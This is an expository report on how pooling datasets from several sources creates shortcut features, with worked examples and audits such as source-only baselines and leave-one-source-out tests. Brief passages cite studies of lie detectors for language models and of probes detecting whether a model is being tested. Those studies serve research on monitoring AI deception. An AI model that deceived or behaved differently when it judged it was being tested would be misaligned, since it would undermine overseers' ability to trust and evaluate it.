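# Shortcut features and attribution rankings in pooled AI evaluation datasets

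## Pooled evaluation datasets and the shortcuts they create

A pool is a dataset that combines examples from several sources, such as benchmarks, hospitals, websites, text generators or single collection efforts. Researchers use pools to train and test classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes. There are usually two classes, such as lie and honest answer, or pneumonia and no pneumonia. Each example has a label that gives its correct class. Examples with the property the classifier should detect are positives, and the others are negatives.

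People pool datasets because positive and negative examples rarely come from the same source. A lie detector for language models, for instance, needs examples that someone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks them. Most chatbots play an honest assistant by default, and researchers have struggled to make that assistant deceive anyone, so they stage the deception in fictional scenarios. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) combines 28 families of material into one set of 163,016 transcripts. Many families reuse existing datasets with a follow-up question added. Others come from deception games, or from conversations in which a prompt tells or pressures the model to lie.

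Other fields pool for much the same reason:

- For malicious prompts, Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets, most of which hold only malicious or only benign prompts.
- For AI-written text, benchmark builders scrape human documents from archives and get the machine documents directly from a language model.
- For test-like prompts (can a model tell a test from real use?), the tests come from published benchmarks and the real use from chat and coding logs. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use.
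- For X-rays, researchers merge hospital collections. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) uses a pool of 650,982 chest images from six sources in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

Pooling datasets ties the label to the source. When most positives come from one source, anything that reveals the source also predicts the label, so a classifier can score well without detecting lies, machine authorship or pneumonia. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to prevent this by balancing the labels exactly, controlling for length and number of messages, and capping each family at 8,000 rows, but such measures address only the shortcuts that someone anticipated.

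### Scores, features and rankings

Researchers usually test a classifier with cross-validation. They split the pool at random into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. A common metric is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

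A high AUC doesn't show how a classifier tells the classes apart, so people examine its features, the properties of an input that it uses. A feature of a text can be as simple as the number of line breaks. With language models, the features often come from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a text. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on these activations. Probes are hard to interpret because single activations tend to mix unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that decomposes the activations into a much larger number of directions, only a few of which are active at any one time. Each direction is called a sparse-autoencoder feature, and researchers hope it represents a single concept.

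An attribution measures how much a feature contributed to a model's output, on one example or on average. In a linear model, the simplest attribution is the feature's value times its weight. An attribution ranking orders features by the size of their average attribution, and many papers present it as a list of the "most important features".

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, made such rankings for detectors of AI-written text, using a popular attribution method called SHAP. They trained detectors on 30 linguistic features, on two benchmark corpora, and the features at the top differed markedly from one corpus to the other. One corpus took its human writing largely from fiction, the other from places like Wikipedia, Reddit and WikiHow. If the rankings described machine authorship, one would expect them to look more alike. (The corpora also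 differ in how the machine texts came about, so some of the disagreement may be legitimate.)

### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularise the term "shortcut" by applying it to a range of known failures. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. For example, a classifier that relies on grass to identify cows may recognise them on grassland but miss them elsewhere.

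They also trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned these positions, so it did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes moved. The original task can be solved by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A random test split cannot show which rule a network has learned, because the training and test images share the same regularities. Cross-validation on a pooled dataset has the same limitation.

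*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) separates two origins of misleading correlations. Some exist in the world, such as the tendency of waterbirds to appear in front of water more often than landbirds do. Others come from sampling, as when every waterbird picture in a dataset has a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. Pooling datasets adds correlations of the second kind. In a pool, a shortcut is therefore a feature that predicts the label because of how the pool was built, while a genuine signal predicts it because of the property under study.

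The boundary between shortcuts and legitimate evidence is not always clear. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten sets of scientific documents and found that human and machine abstracts differ in average word length in some of them. They count this as a real difference in style, and so as legitimate evidence, but add that even real stylistic features can reverse in other settings.

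Many shortcuts rely on a source marker, a feature that reveals where an example came from. Some markers are specific to one source. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that could identify hospital systems from features such as a metal token on the scan, and used each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

Other markers are shared by several sources. Three of Voznyuk and Grabovoy's ten sets consist of abstracts from the preprint archive arXiv, and later sets inherited their human texts from earlier ones. The human abstracts had mostly kept the line breaks of their source files, while many of the machine abstracts were a single block of text. Test format is also a shared marker. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe to separate questions from three benchmarks from the opening messages of real chats, then had chat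 messages rewritten as benchmark questions. The probe classed 94.5 per cent of the rewritten messages as tests. Rewriting chat messages in an academic tone, without the benchmark template, had almost no effect. She used one model with 8 billion parameters, and the result may not apply to larger ones. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that the balance shifts from format to context as models grow.

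In lie detection, the shared marker is often the system prompt, the instruction that opens a conversation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) note that several earlier probes were trained on data in which the system prompt alone reveals the label, sometimes because it explicitly asks for honesty or deception. They tested eight earlier probes on examples where truth conflicts with another concept, such as obedience to an instruction or the likelihood of the answer, and every probe failed at least one test.

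The third kind, which Fomin calls context-dependent shortcuts, is harder to spot because the feature need not mark any source. It occurs in both positives and negatives in many places, and its link with the label depends on which sources are pooled and in what proportions. Line breaks would become such a shortcut if someone merged two of Voznyuk and Grabovoy's sets. In the arXiv abstracts, line breaks indicate a human author, but in the set of paper introductions, 24 per cent of the machine texts contain them and none of the human texts do. Whether line breaks indicated human or machine text in the merged pool would depend on how many documents came from each set.

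Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's transcripts of real use and found that the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variance in the scores. In an unconfounded set, it should explain none. Changing the mix of models that wrote the transcripts can even change which judge ranks as the most perceptive.

### The four-source example

An invented pool, which this report calls the four-source example, illustrates the mechanism. It combines four sources, A, B, C and D, with 1,000 items each. The share of positives is 90 per cent in A, 80 in B, 10 in C and 20 in D. A marker S is present on every item in A and B and on no item in C and D. In every source, a genuine cue G is present in 70 per cent of the positives and 30 per cent of the negatives.

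A logistic regression fitted to S and G, with no penalty on large weights, gives each feature a weight. It adds the weights of the features that are present to a constant and converts the sum into a probability. The model predicts "positive" when the sum is above zero, which corresponds to a probability above one half. With a single yes-or-no feature, the weight is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive when the feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

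A and B together hold 1,700 positives and 300 negatives. C and D hold the reverse. The odds of a positive are therefore 0.85/0.15 with S and 0.15/0.85 without it, and the weight of S is

2 ln(0.85/0.15) = 3.47.

G is present in 1,400 of the 2,000 positives and 600 of the 2,000 negatives. The odds are 0.7/0.3 with it and 0.3/0.7 without it, so the weight of G is

2 ln(0.7/0.3) = 1.69.

Among positives, and likewise among negatives, G is equally common with and without S, so fitting the two features together leaves both weights unchanged. The constant is −2.58, minus half the sum of the weights. That gives four possible sums:

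| S | G | Positives | Negatives | Sum | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 1,190 | 90 | +2.58 | 0.93 | positive |
| present | absent | 510 | 210 | +0.89 | 0.71 | positive |
| absent | present | 210 | 510 | −0.89 | 0.29 | negative |
| absent | absent | 90 | 1,190 | −2.58 | 0.07 | negative |

The model's decision always equals S. G changes the predicted probability, for instance from 0.71 to 0.93, but never moves it across 0.5. The model is right on 1,190 + 510 + 510 + 1,190 = 3,400 of the 4,000 items, or 85 per cent, and it would be right on the same number without G. In source A, it calls every item positive and is right 90 per cent of the time.

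For the AUC, take the rows from top to bottom. Multiply the share of positives in each row by the share of negatives in lower rows plus half the share in the same row, since ties count half:

0.595 × 0.9775 + 0.255 × 0.9025 + 0.105 × 0.7225 + 0.045 × 0.2975 = 0.90.

Within any one source, S is constant and only G can separate the items. A random positive has G and a random negative lacks it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The two tie with probability 0.42, and ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. The other 0.20 of the pooled AUC comes from comparing items across sources. Cross-validation would not reveal this, because each random part contains the four sources in roughly the same proportions.

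S also ranks first by attribution. Each feature is present in half the items, so value times weight averages 1.73 for S and 0.85 for G. This ranking is correct about the model, because S determines every decision, but badly wrong about the property, because S does not help predict the property within any single source.

Real X-rays show the same pattern. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2 per cent showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center, where 1.2 per cent did. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pool, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the Clinical Center. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815,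 about as well as it did within each of its training hospitals. The pooled score was higher largely because it included easy comparisons between images from different hospitals.

### Three questions to keep apart

The questions are whether a model can read the source from the input, whether the model under audit uses that information, and whether that use fails outside the pool. In the four-source example, the answer to all three is yes. S separates sources A and B from C and D, and it determines every decision the audited model makes. In a fifth source where every item carries S but only half are positive, the model would label every item positive and be right half the time.

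A dataset can contain a formatting cue that a detector doesn't use, so Voznyuk and Grabovoy tested for the cue's presence and its use separately. The cue is clearly present in the arXiv sets, where four formatting features alone reach an AUC of between 0.943 and 0.997. To test whether detectors use it, they rewrapped the lines of machine-written abstracts without changing the words. One public detector's score for machine authorship, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.20 to 0.27 more than it did under a placebo edit. The score from another detector, RADAR, barely changed. Some models cannot use the cue at all. The language model DeBERTa, for example, discards line breaks when it splits a text into units, so the raw and rewrapped versions become identical inputs.

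Across all ten sets, neither the strength of the surface cues nor the public detector's reliance on formatting predicted how much performance a trained detector would lose on other data. This was surprising because one result seemed to show a shortcut failing. A different language model, RoBERTa, trained on the raw arXiv sets, had a macro-F1 (performance averaged over the two classes) of at least 0.995 on new documents from the same set. On four benchmarks without the formatting cue it scored 0.333, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer every time. Ten sets are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between either measure and the loss, but the results are a good reason to test for failure directly instead of inferring it.

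A model can also pass an external test while still using a shortcut. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found that some cues with no medical meaning, such as the patient's position, carried over to X-rays from other hospitals.

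## Measuring how much the source gives away

An audit can start before anyone trains a detector or computes an attribution. The first step is to measure how well each example's source alone predicts its label. If the source predicts the label hardly better than chance, a source marker alone is of little use to a classifier. If it predicts the label very well, a high score on the pool proves little, and any attribution ranking computed from the pool needs checking.

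### Sources against labels

The simplest check is a table with one row per source. For the four-source example, it looks like this:

| Source | Positives | Negatives | Best guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | positive | 900 |
| B | 800 | 200 | positive | 800 |
| C | 100 | 900 | negative | 900 |
| D | 200 | 800 | negative | 800 |
| Pool | 2,000 | 2,000 | | 3,400 |

The best guess from the source alone is that source's more common label. If a share p of a source's items is positive, this guess is right for a share max(p, 1 − p) of them. The average of these values, weighted by the size of each source, is the highest accuracy possible from the source alone, which is 0.85 here. The logistic regression fitted to S and G was also right on 85 per cent of the pool, so its accuracy is no evidence that it learned anything beyond each item's source.

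A strong link between source and label may not show up in accuracy, though. In the pneumonia pool of Zech and colleagues, fewer than half the images from each hospital were positive, so the best guess is "no pneumonia" at both, and knowing the hospital doesn't improve accuracy. Yet the hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, so it makes sense to report the source's AUC as well. In the four-source example, ranking the items by their source's share of positives gives an AUC of 0.875.

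Mutual information also catches such cases. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. For a yes-or-no label with a share p of positives, the uncertainty is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when every item has the same label. The four-source pool is balanced, so the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. It is 0.47 bits within A and C and 0.72 within B and D, which averages to 0.60. Knowing the source therefore provides 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 bits. The genuine cue G provides 1 − H(0.7) = 0.12 bits. The marker S provides 1 − H(0.85) = 0.39 bits, nearly as much as the source itself, even though it can't tell A from B or C from D.

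Both measures are too high when a pool has many small sources, because one label will be ahead in each of them by luck. If every source had ten items and coin flips decided the labels, guessing each source's majority label would still be right about 62 per cent of the time. To correct for this, one can choose the guesses using half of the items and score them on the other half, or shuffle the labels many times to see how high the figure gets by chance.

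A source with only one class is a harder problem. If every item from A were positive, everything typical of A's items, from their file format to their vocabulary, would go with the positive label, and there would be no negatives from A to show which of these features matter. Every comparison between a positive from A and a negative would also compare two sources. Collecting more positives from A wouldn't help. Adjusting statistically for source wouldn't help either, because it would also remove any information A's items could provide about the property.

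Breast-cancer screening provides an extreme case. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) combines data from a Canadian screening programme with two public collections of mammograms. The programme has 5,997 exams, of which 149 were suspicious. The public collections have 1,644 and 1,775 cases, all with biopsied abnormalities. If every case were pooled, labelling every screening exam normal and every public case abnormal would be right 98.4 per cent of the time.

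The table is worth repeating with other columns, because sources with the same share of positives can differ in length, language, file format, date, the model or scanner that produced each item, and the subtype of positive. For example, the two mammography collections consist mostly of clear lesions, while the screening programme's findings are subtle. One of the two collections also contains scanned film instead of digital images.

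Negative examples also differ between sources. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained car and person detectors on each of six image datasets, then tested them on positives from the same dataset and negatives from all six. For three popular datasets, performance was about 20 per cent lower than with the dataset's own negatives.

### Predicting the label without the content

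A table covers only the differences that someone thought to record and compare. A source-only baseline, which predicts the label from metadata or other input without the task content, can combine many weak clues at once. Its score shows how well one can predict the label without doing the task.

In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) built a baseline of this kind for a widely used set of children's chest X-rays. The set has 5,216 training images and 624 official test images, each either normal or showing pneumonia. Their predictor combined many small decision trees and used each file's pixel dimensions, aspect ratio, file size, bytes per pixel, image mode and JPEG compression tables, but none of its pixels. Under five-fold cross-validation within the training pool, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.992. Balanced accuracy is the average of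 the shares of correct answers in the two classes, so 0.5 is chance. When fitted on the whole training pool and tested on the official test images, the predictor scored 0.496.

So the two classes in the training pool must have gone through different storage or processing, and the difference doesn't carry over to the official test images. Merging the two parts and splitting them again at random puts the same file signatures into both training and test data. Vangala and colleagues cite two studies that did this, with accuracies of 0.937 and 0.988. In their own comparison, the network with the highest AUC had an accuracy of 0.858 on the official split. The studies used different models and settings, so the gap doesn't measure the shortcut's effect.

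According to the paper, the file-only result also doesn't prove that any network uses the shortcut. Networks receive pixels, not file headers, although how an image was stored can leave traces in its pixels. That same network reached an AUC of 0.974 on the official test images, where the file pattern no longer works, so it must have learned something else as well.

For photographs, a comparable baseline uses the background. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes earlier work by Model and Shamir, who cut a small, seemingly blank patch out of each image in several object-recognition sets. The patches contained no part of the object, so any success at naming it had to come from how people took or processed the pictures.

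To test a multiple-choice benchmark for shortcuts, researchers usually give a language model the answer options without the question. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) argue in *BenchMarker* that a high score often isn't proof of shortcuts, though many have treated it as such. In one of their examples, the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might work out that the question is probably about recycling, in which case it has more or less answered the question.

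Three strong language models answered each item from the options alone and also guessed the missing question, to distinguish using a shortcut from inferring the question. An item counted as a shortcut only if the models chose the right answer and a judge model found that the guessed question didn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, this reduced the share of suspect items from 83 per cent to 6 per cent.

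The 6 per cent is approximate, since the judge agreed with human annotators on only 82 per cent of validation items. Memorisation may be a third explanation for some of the successes, since Balepur and colleagues found 47 per cent of TruthfulQA online, and a model that has memorised an item could recall the question from its options. A high score is much easier to interpret when the baseline's input contains no task content, as with file headers and blank patches, than when it contains some, as with answer options.

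Membership-inference tests have done especially poorly against source-only baselines. Such a test is meant to determine whether a given text was in a language model's training data. To evaluate one, researchers need texts that were in the data (members) and texts that weren't, and these usually come from different periods or collections. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) wrote simple "blind" predictors that never query the language model. These beat the best published tests on all eight evaluation sets they tried.

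One of the eight, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its non-members from pages from 2023 onwards. A rule that labels a text a member if all its dates are before 2023 caught 52.3 per cent of the members while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the non-members. The best published test caught 43.2 per cent at the same false-positive rate, and a classifier based on word counts caught 94.7 per cent.

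Using more closely matched sources didn't fully solve the problem. Another dataset compares scientific articles from February 2023 with articles from March 2023. The March articles were about 25 times more likely to contain "GPT-4" or a tag from one conference's template. A blind predictor still slightly outperformed the best published test, catching 2.7 per cent of members against 2.5 per cent when 1 per cent of non-members were wrongly flagged.

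A third set, LAION-MI, was designed to avoid such differences. Its builders translated the non-members' captions into English, trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and kept a subset on which the groups were hard to distinguish on average. By searching for rare telltale strings, Das and colleagues still identified 8.9 per cent of the members at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, compared with 2.5 per cent for the best published test. An average measure such as the AUC can therefore look acceptable even when a minority of examples contain obvious markers, so it helps to check how many examples a baseline can identify with very few errors as well.

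Auditors have since built blind baselines into the test itself as a control. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the auditors repeat each test on a model with entirely different training data and count only accuracy above this baseline as a signal.

The same subtraction is useful for a pooled detector, but the remainder doesn't measure genuine skill. In the four-source example, the model with S and G has a pooled AUC of 0.90, less than 0.03 above the 0.875 from the source alone. Yet G gives an AUC of 0.70 within every source, well above chance. The excess is small because the source already determines the outcome of most comparisons between positives and negatives. When the excess is small, the pooled score is weak evidence of skill, and skill has to be measured within sources.

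### Predicting the source from the content

Some source markers are in the content itself, such as the grain of scanned film, so a baseline without content will miss them. To find these markers, one trains a source classifier, which receives the same input as the detector but predicts each example's source.

The idea goes back to Name That Dataset, a game Torralba and Efros introduced in their 2011 paper. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve object-recognition datasets and trained a linear classifier on simple image descriptors. It identified the right dataset for 39 per cent of new images, against 8 per cent by chance. Some of this accuracy was expected, because the datasets had different purposes and some contained more city scenes while others contained more single objects. So they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, and the classifier was right 61 per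 cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. One dataset had more side views of cars, and another had a lot of racing cars.

A neural network can often tell which dataset an image came from, even when the datasets are large and varied. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) tested this on three huge collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. After training on a million images from each, a modern network named the right collection for 84.7 per cent of new images, compared with 33.3 per cent by chance. Twenty volunteers with a machine-learning background averaged 45.4 per cent, though they could browse the training images for as long as they liked. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 per cent.

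As a control, they also drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from a single collection and trained a network to tell them apart. The network could memorise small training sets but stayed at chance on new images. This rules out the possibility that the procedure finds differences where there are none.

Researchers disagree about what the network had picked up on. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise, distorted the colours and lowered the resolution, and accuracy never fell below 68 per cent. They concluded that the network used more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, point to resizing artefacts, which these changes leave largely intact. The collections differ in the original size of their images, and shrinking everything to a common size leaves traces that depend on the original size.

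Their experiments make a strong case. They gave trained source classifiers 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and the classifiers assigned between 75 and 83 per cent of them to DataComp. They then trained networks only on the residue of resizing, which is the difference between an image and a copy shrunk and enlarged again. These networks reached 88 to 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 to 87 per cent for networks trained on the images themselves. Resizing the images in two steps to blur the artefacts reduced accuracy to between 68 and 72 per cent. That is still about twice the chance level, so either some artefacts survived or the networks used other clues.

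Saleknia and Sabokrou suggest replacing source classifiers with clustering. When they grouped the images by the features of a general-purpose vision network, without using source labels, the groups matched the collections for only 47 per cent of the images. Clustering may be a fair measure of how much the subject matter differs, but it is too lenient for a shortcut audit. A linear classifier trained on the same features identified the right collection 67 per cent of the time, so a detector built on those features could do so too. For such an audit, a resizing artefact that correlates with the label is as much of a problem as a difference in subject matter.

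In medicine, the sources are often hospitals, and researchers tend to hope that careful preprocessing will make images from different hospitals comparable. *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts* (Souza, Wilms and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,880 brain scans from 41 sites. A network identified the site with 85 per cent accuracy, and matching the brightness distribution of every scan to a common reference did not change the accuracy. A network that received only maps of how each brain's shape deviated from a standard brain still reached 54 per cent. When the researchers divided the scans at random into ten artificial sites, accuracy was about 10 per cent, which is chance.

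Chest X-rays are even easier to trace. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, took 100,000 frontal images from each of four public datasets, three American and one Spanish. They converted the images to the same file format and size, cropped them to the lungs, and covered the upper corners, where text and markers often appear. They also kept each patient's images together so that the network couldn't succeed by recognising a patient. The network identified the dataset with 99.3 per cent accuracy, and still reached 99.0 per cent when everything but the heart and lungs was removed.

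They then shuffled all the pixels of each cropped image, which destroys any anatomy and leaves only the mix of brightness values. The score was still 62.5 per cent, where chance is 25 per cent. In a separate test on the unshuffled cropped images, they trained with thirteen kinds of random distortion meant to hide differences in intensity and texture. This lowered the score only from 99.3 to 98.3 per cent.

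The mammography study found the most complete separation between collections. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues preprocessed all three collections with the same cropping, orientation and brightness scaling. They passed the images through a network that others had trained on mammograms and, without changing it, trained a linear layer on top to identify each image's collection. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the three collections, was 0.9998.

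### What the score means for the detector

A high score shows that the source is encoded in the input, or in the features a network computes from it, but not that a detector trained for another task uses this information. Networks encode many things that their task doesn't require. For example, Liu and He took a network that was trained to fill in missing parts of images and had not been trained on the three web collections. A linear classifier on its features still identified the right collection 76 per cent of the time.

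The mammography study illustrates this well, partly because its authors draw the opposite conclusion. A screening model they trained on the Canadian programme alone had an AUC of 0.737 on held-out exams from that programme. When they added abnormal cases from one or both of the other collections to the training set, the AUC fell to between 0.620 and 0.644. They attribute the drop largely to the model learning to recognise the source instead of the disease. That is plausible, since every outside image in training was positive and the features reveal the source almost perfectly.

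But another of their results is hard to reconcile with it. They also tested the models on mixed sets, where all the negatives came from the screening programme and the positives included outside cases. A model that sorted images by source would have ranked almost every outside case above the negatives. Judging by the sizes of the collections, outside cases probably made up most of the positives, so its AUC should have been far above that of the original model. The actual values were about 0.65. The screening models seem to have made little use of the available source signal. The added cases may have done harm in some other way, for instance by teaching the model to look for obvious lesions when the screening programme's findings are subtle.

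A source classifier can also score above chance by detecting the property itself. In the four-source example, G, a genuine cue, is most common in A and least common in C. A classifier that uses only G, predicting A when it is present and C when it is absent, identifies the right source for 33 per cent of the items, against 25 per cent by chance. The same effect may be present in Souza and colleagues' study of brain scans, about half of which came from people with Parkinson's disease, since they found that disease status contributed significantly to the network's success in identifying the site.

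The remedy is to train the source classifier on positives and negatives separately. Among positives, G is present in 70 per cent of the items in every source, so it no longer helps identify the source, while S still separates A and B from C and D. Splitting by class can also reveal differences that don't show in the overall figure. Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the training pool of their X-ray set from the official test images, and its AUC was 0.697 overall but 0.898 for normal images. The AUC was 0.503 with shuffled labels, and 0.542 between their own training and validation parts, which came from the same pool.

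Low scores need just as much care, because a network may fail to extract information that is there. Dack and Dai reduced their X-rays to thin outlines of the organs and trained three networks on them. A vision transformer scored 61 per cent, but an older convolutional network scored 89 per cent on the same outlines. The amount of training data also matters. Without any augmentation (random changes to the training images), Liu and He's network was right 43 per cent of the time with 10,000 images per collection and 77 per cent with a million. A low score from a weak or poorly trained source classifier therefore doesn't show that a pool is free of source cues. The classifier should be at least as powerful as the detector under audit, and should train on as many examples.

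The source classifier should also receive exactly the same input as the detector. A classifier given raw text may use line breaks that are removed before the text reaches a DeBERTa-based detector, and one given shortened text may miss a marker near the end.

It is better to judge a source classifier by how well its guesses predict the label than by how often they name the right source. Even the best possible classifier can have a modest score on the second measure if several sources share the only marker. S narrows the four sources down to two, so a classifier that relies on it is right only half the time, yet S carries 0.39 of the 0.40 bits that the source provides about the label. On the other hand, if half the items in each source were positive, a classifier could name all four sources without error, but the source by itself would provide no information about the label. To measure how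 well the guesses predict the label, one can replace each item's true source with the guessed one, rebuild the table of sources and labels, and recompute the best accuracy and the mutual information. For a classifier that uses only S, this gives 0.85 and 0.39 bits.

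## Holding out whole sources

A source classifier shows that a detector could recognise the sources, but it doesn't measure how much of the detector's score depends on having seen those sources in training. Leave-one-source-out evaluation measures this directly by training the detector on all sources but one, testing it on the source left out, and repeating this for each source.

Ordinary cross-validation tends to overestimate performance on new sources because, as *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) explains, every source appears in both the training and the test parts. Leave-one-source-out evaluation is also biased, usually towards underestimating it, because each model trains without one source that the final model will have and so may do slightly worse. More folds would reduce this kind of bias in ordinary cross-validation,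 but here they would require more sources.

Testing on new examples from the training sources can considerably overstate performance. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, trained models on X-rays, CT scans, heart recordings, lung sounds and discharge notes. The average AUC was 0.87 on new patients from the training dataset and 0.68 on data from elsewhere. Fomin's prompt classifiers also did worse on left-out datasets than in cross-validation.

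The procedure is:

1. Decide which items belong to one source, and remove duplicates.
2. Set one source aside. Fit everything on the remaining sources, including the vocabulary, the scaling of the features, any feature selection and the decision threshold.
3. Score the held-out source once.
4. Repeat for every source, and report each result as well as the average.
5. For comparison, compute the score that ordinary cross-validation gives on the same source.

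Step 2 is easy to violate when choosing between models. If someone trains twenty versions and keeps the one that does best on the held-out source, they have used that source to select the model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for generalising to new domains is incomplete until it specifies how to select a model. The paper compared such methods under the same conditions on seven datasets, and none clearly beat ordinary training. One safe option is to hold out a second source for model selection, although this leaves even less training data.

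Holding out a source is also less reliable when the model is pretrained. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the standard definition of the task doesn't address pretrained weights and considers only a single test domain. A language model may have read a public benchmark during pretraining, in which case the benchmark was held out only from the final stage of training. With a single held-out source, the result may depend more on that source than on the detector.

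### Deciding what counts as one source

Two datasets with different names can effectively be the same source. Some of Voznyuk and Grabovoy's text collections, for instance, share human documents. If an auditor holds out one of these and trains on another, the detector has already been trained on much of the test data. A single dataset can also contain several sources, since one hospital's collection may come from several scanners that leave different traces. A sensible rule is to group items that share any step of construction that could leave a mark, such as a template, a text generator or a scraped archive.

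Holding out a whole category of sources can also make sense. In a lie-detection pool, leaving out one deception game tests how well the detector performs on a new game after training on others, while leaving out all of them tests how well it performs on a new kind of deception. The second test is usually harder and leaves less data for training, but it is closer to what a user faces if nobody knows what real deception will look like.

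Duplicates should be dealt with before the split. In a fake-news corpus discussed below, 19.4 per cent of the test articles in a naive random split also appeared word for word in the training set. When the same item appears in a training source and the held-out source, it is best to delete the training copy, so that the held-out source stays unchanged. Exact matching misses near-duplicates, such as lightly edited newswire stories, so a search for long shared passages is also needed. Images of one patient, or several continuations of one prompt, should stay on the same side of the split.

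### Choosing a metric

An AUC needs at least one positive and one negative, so it is undefined for a source with only one class. For such a source, one can fix the threshold on the training sources and report the share of positives caught or the share of negatives wrongly flagged. One can also hold out a positive source and a negative source together and compute an AUC on the pair, but that AUC compares items across sources, so a shared marker can still inflate it.

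Computing one AUC from the held-out scores of all folds can give a badly wrong result, because a different model produced each fold's scores. In the four-source example, suppose the model ignores its input and outputs the share of positives in its training data. When A is held out, 1,100 of the other 3,000 items are positive, so every item in A gets 0.37. Items in B get 0.40, those in C 0.63 and those in D 0.60. All items within a source tie, so the AUC for each source is 0.5, as it should be for a model that ignores its input. The pooled AUC is 0.125, because the pooled scores rank the sources C, D, B, A, the exact reverse of their order by true share of positives.

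The effect is milder for a model with real predictors. With S as the only feature, the AUC is 0.85 on the pool and 0.825 on the pooled held-out scores. The marker is as informative as before, but the AUC falls because source A, which has the most positives, now gets lower scores than source B.

Computing an AUC for each source and averaging the results avoids the problem. In the four-source example, the model with S and G then scores 0.70 on every held-out source. When trained on all four sources, it also scores 0.70 within each of them, so the gap between 0.70 and its pooled AUC of 0.90 does not show a failure to transfer. This is why step 5 compares the two procedures on the same source.

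Accuracy and F1 have a different weakness because they depend on the share of positives. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positives that the detector flags), so it is low if either is low. If the held-out source has a much smaller share of positives than the training data, precision can fall sharply even though the detector is no worse at telling the classes apart.

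### Prior-matched evaluation in a fake-news corpus

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits ISOT, a popular corpus for training fake-news detectors. ISOT combines 21,417 genuine articles from Reuters, a news agency, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The subject field has two possible values for genuine articles and six different ones for fake articles, so a classifier given only this field reached an F1 of 1.000.

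The text contains more obvious clues, such as the agency's name, which appears in 99.2 per cent of the genuine articles and 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. Verma discarded the subject field, removed the agency's name and deleted duplicates, but the F1 of a logistic regression on word counts fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest weights lowered it only to 0.926. The most influential words included "said" and the names of weekdays for genuine articles, and "video" and "featured image" for fake ones. These words reflect the publishing habits of a newswire and a website, which are too numerous to remove one by one.

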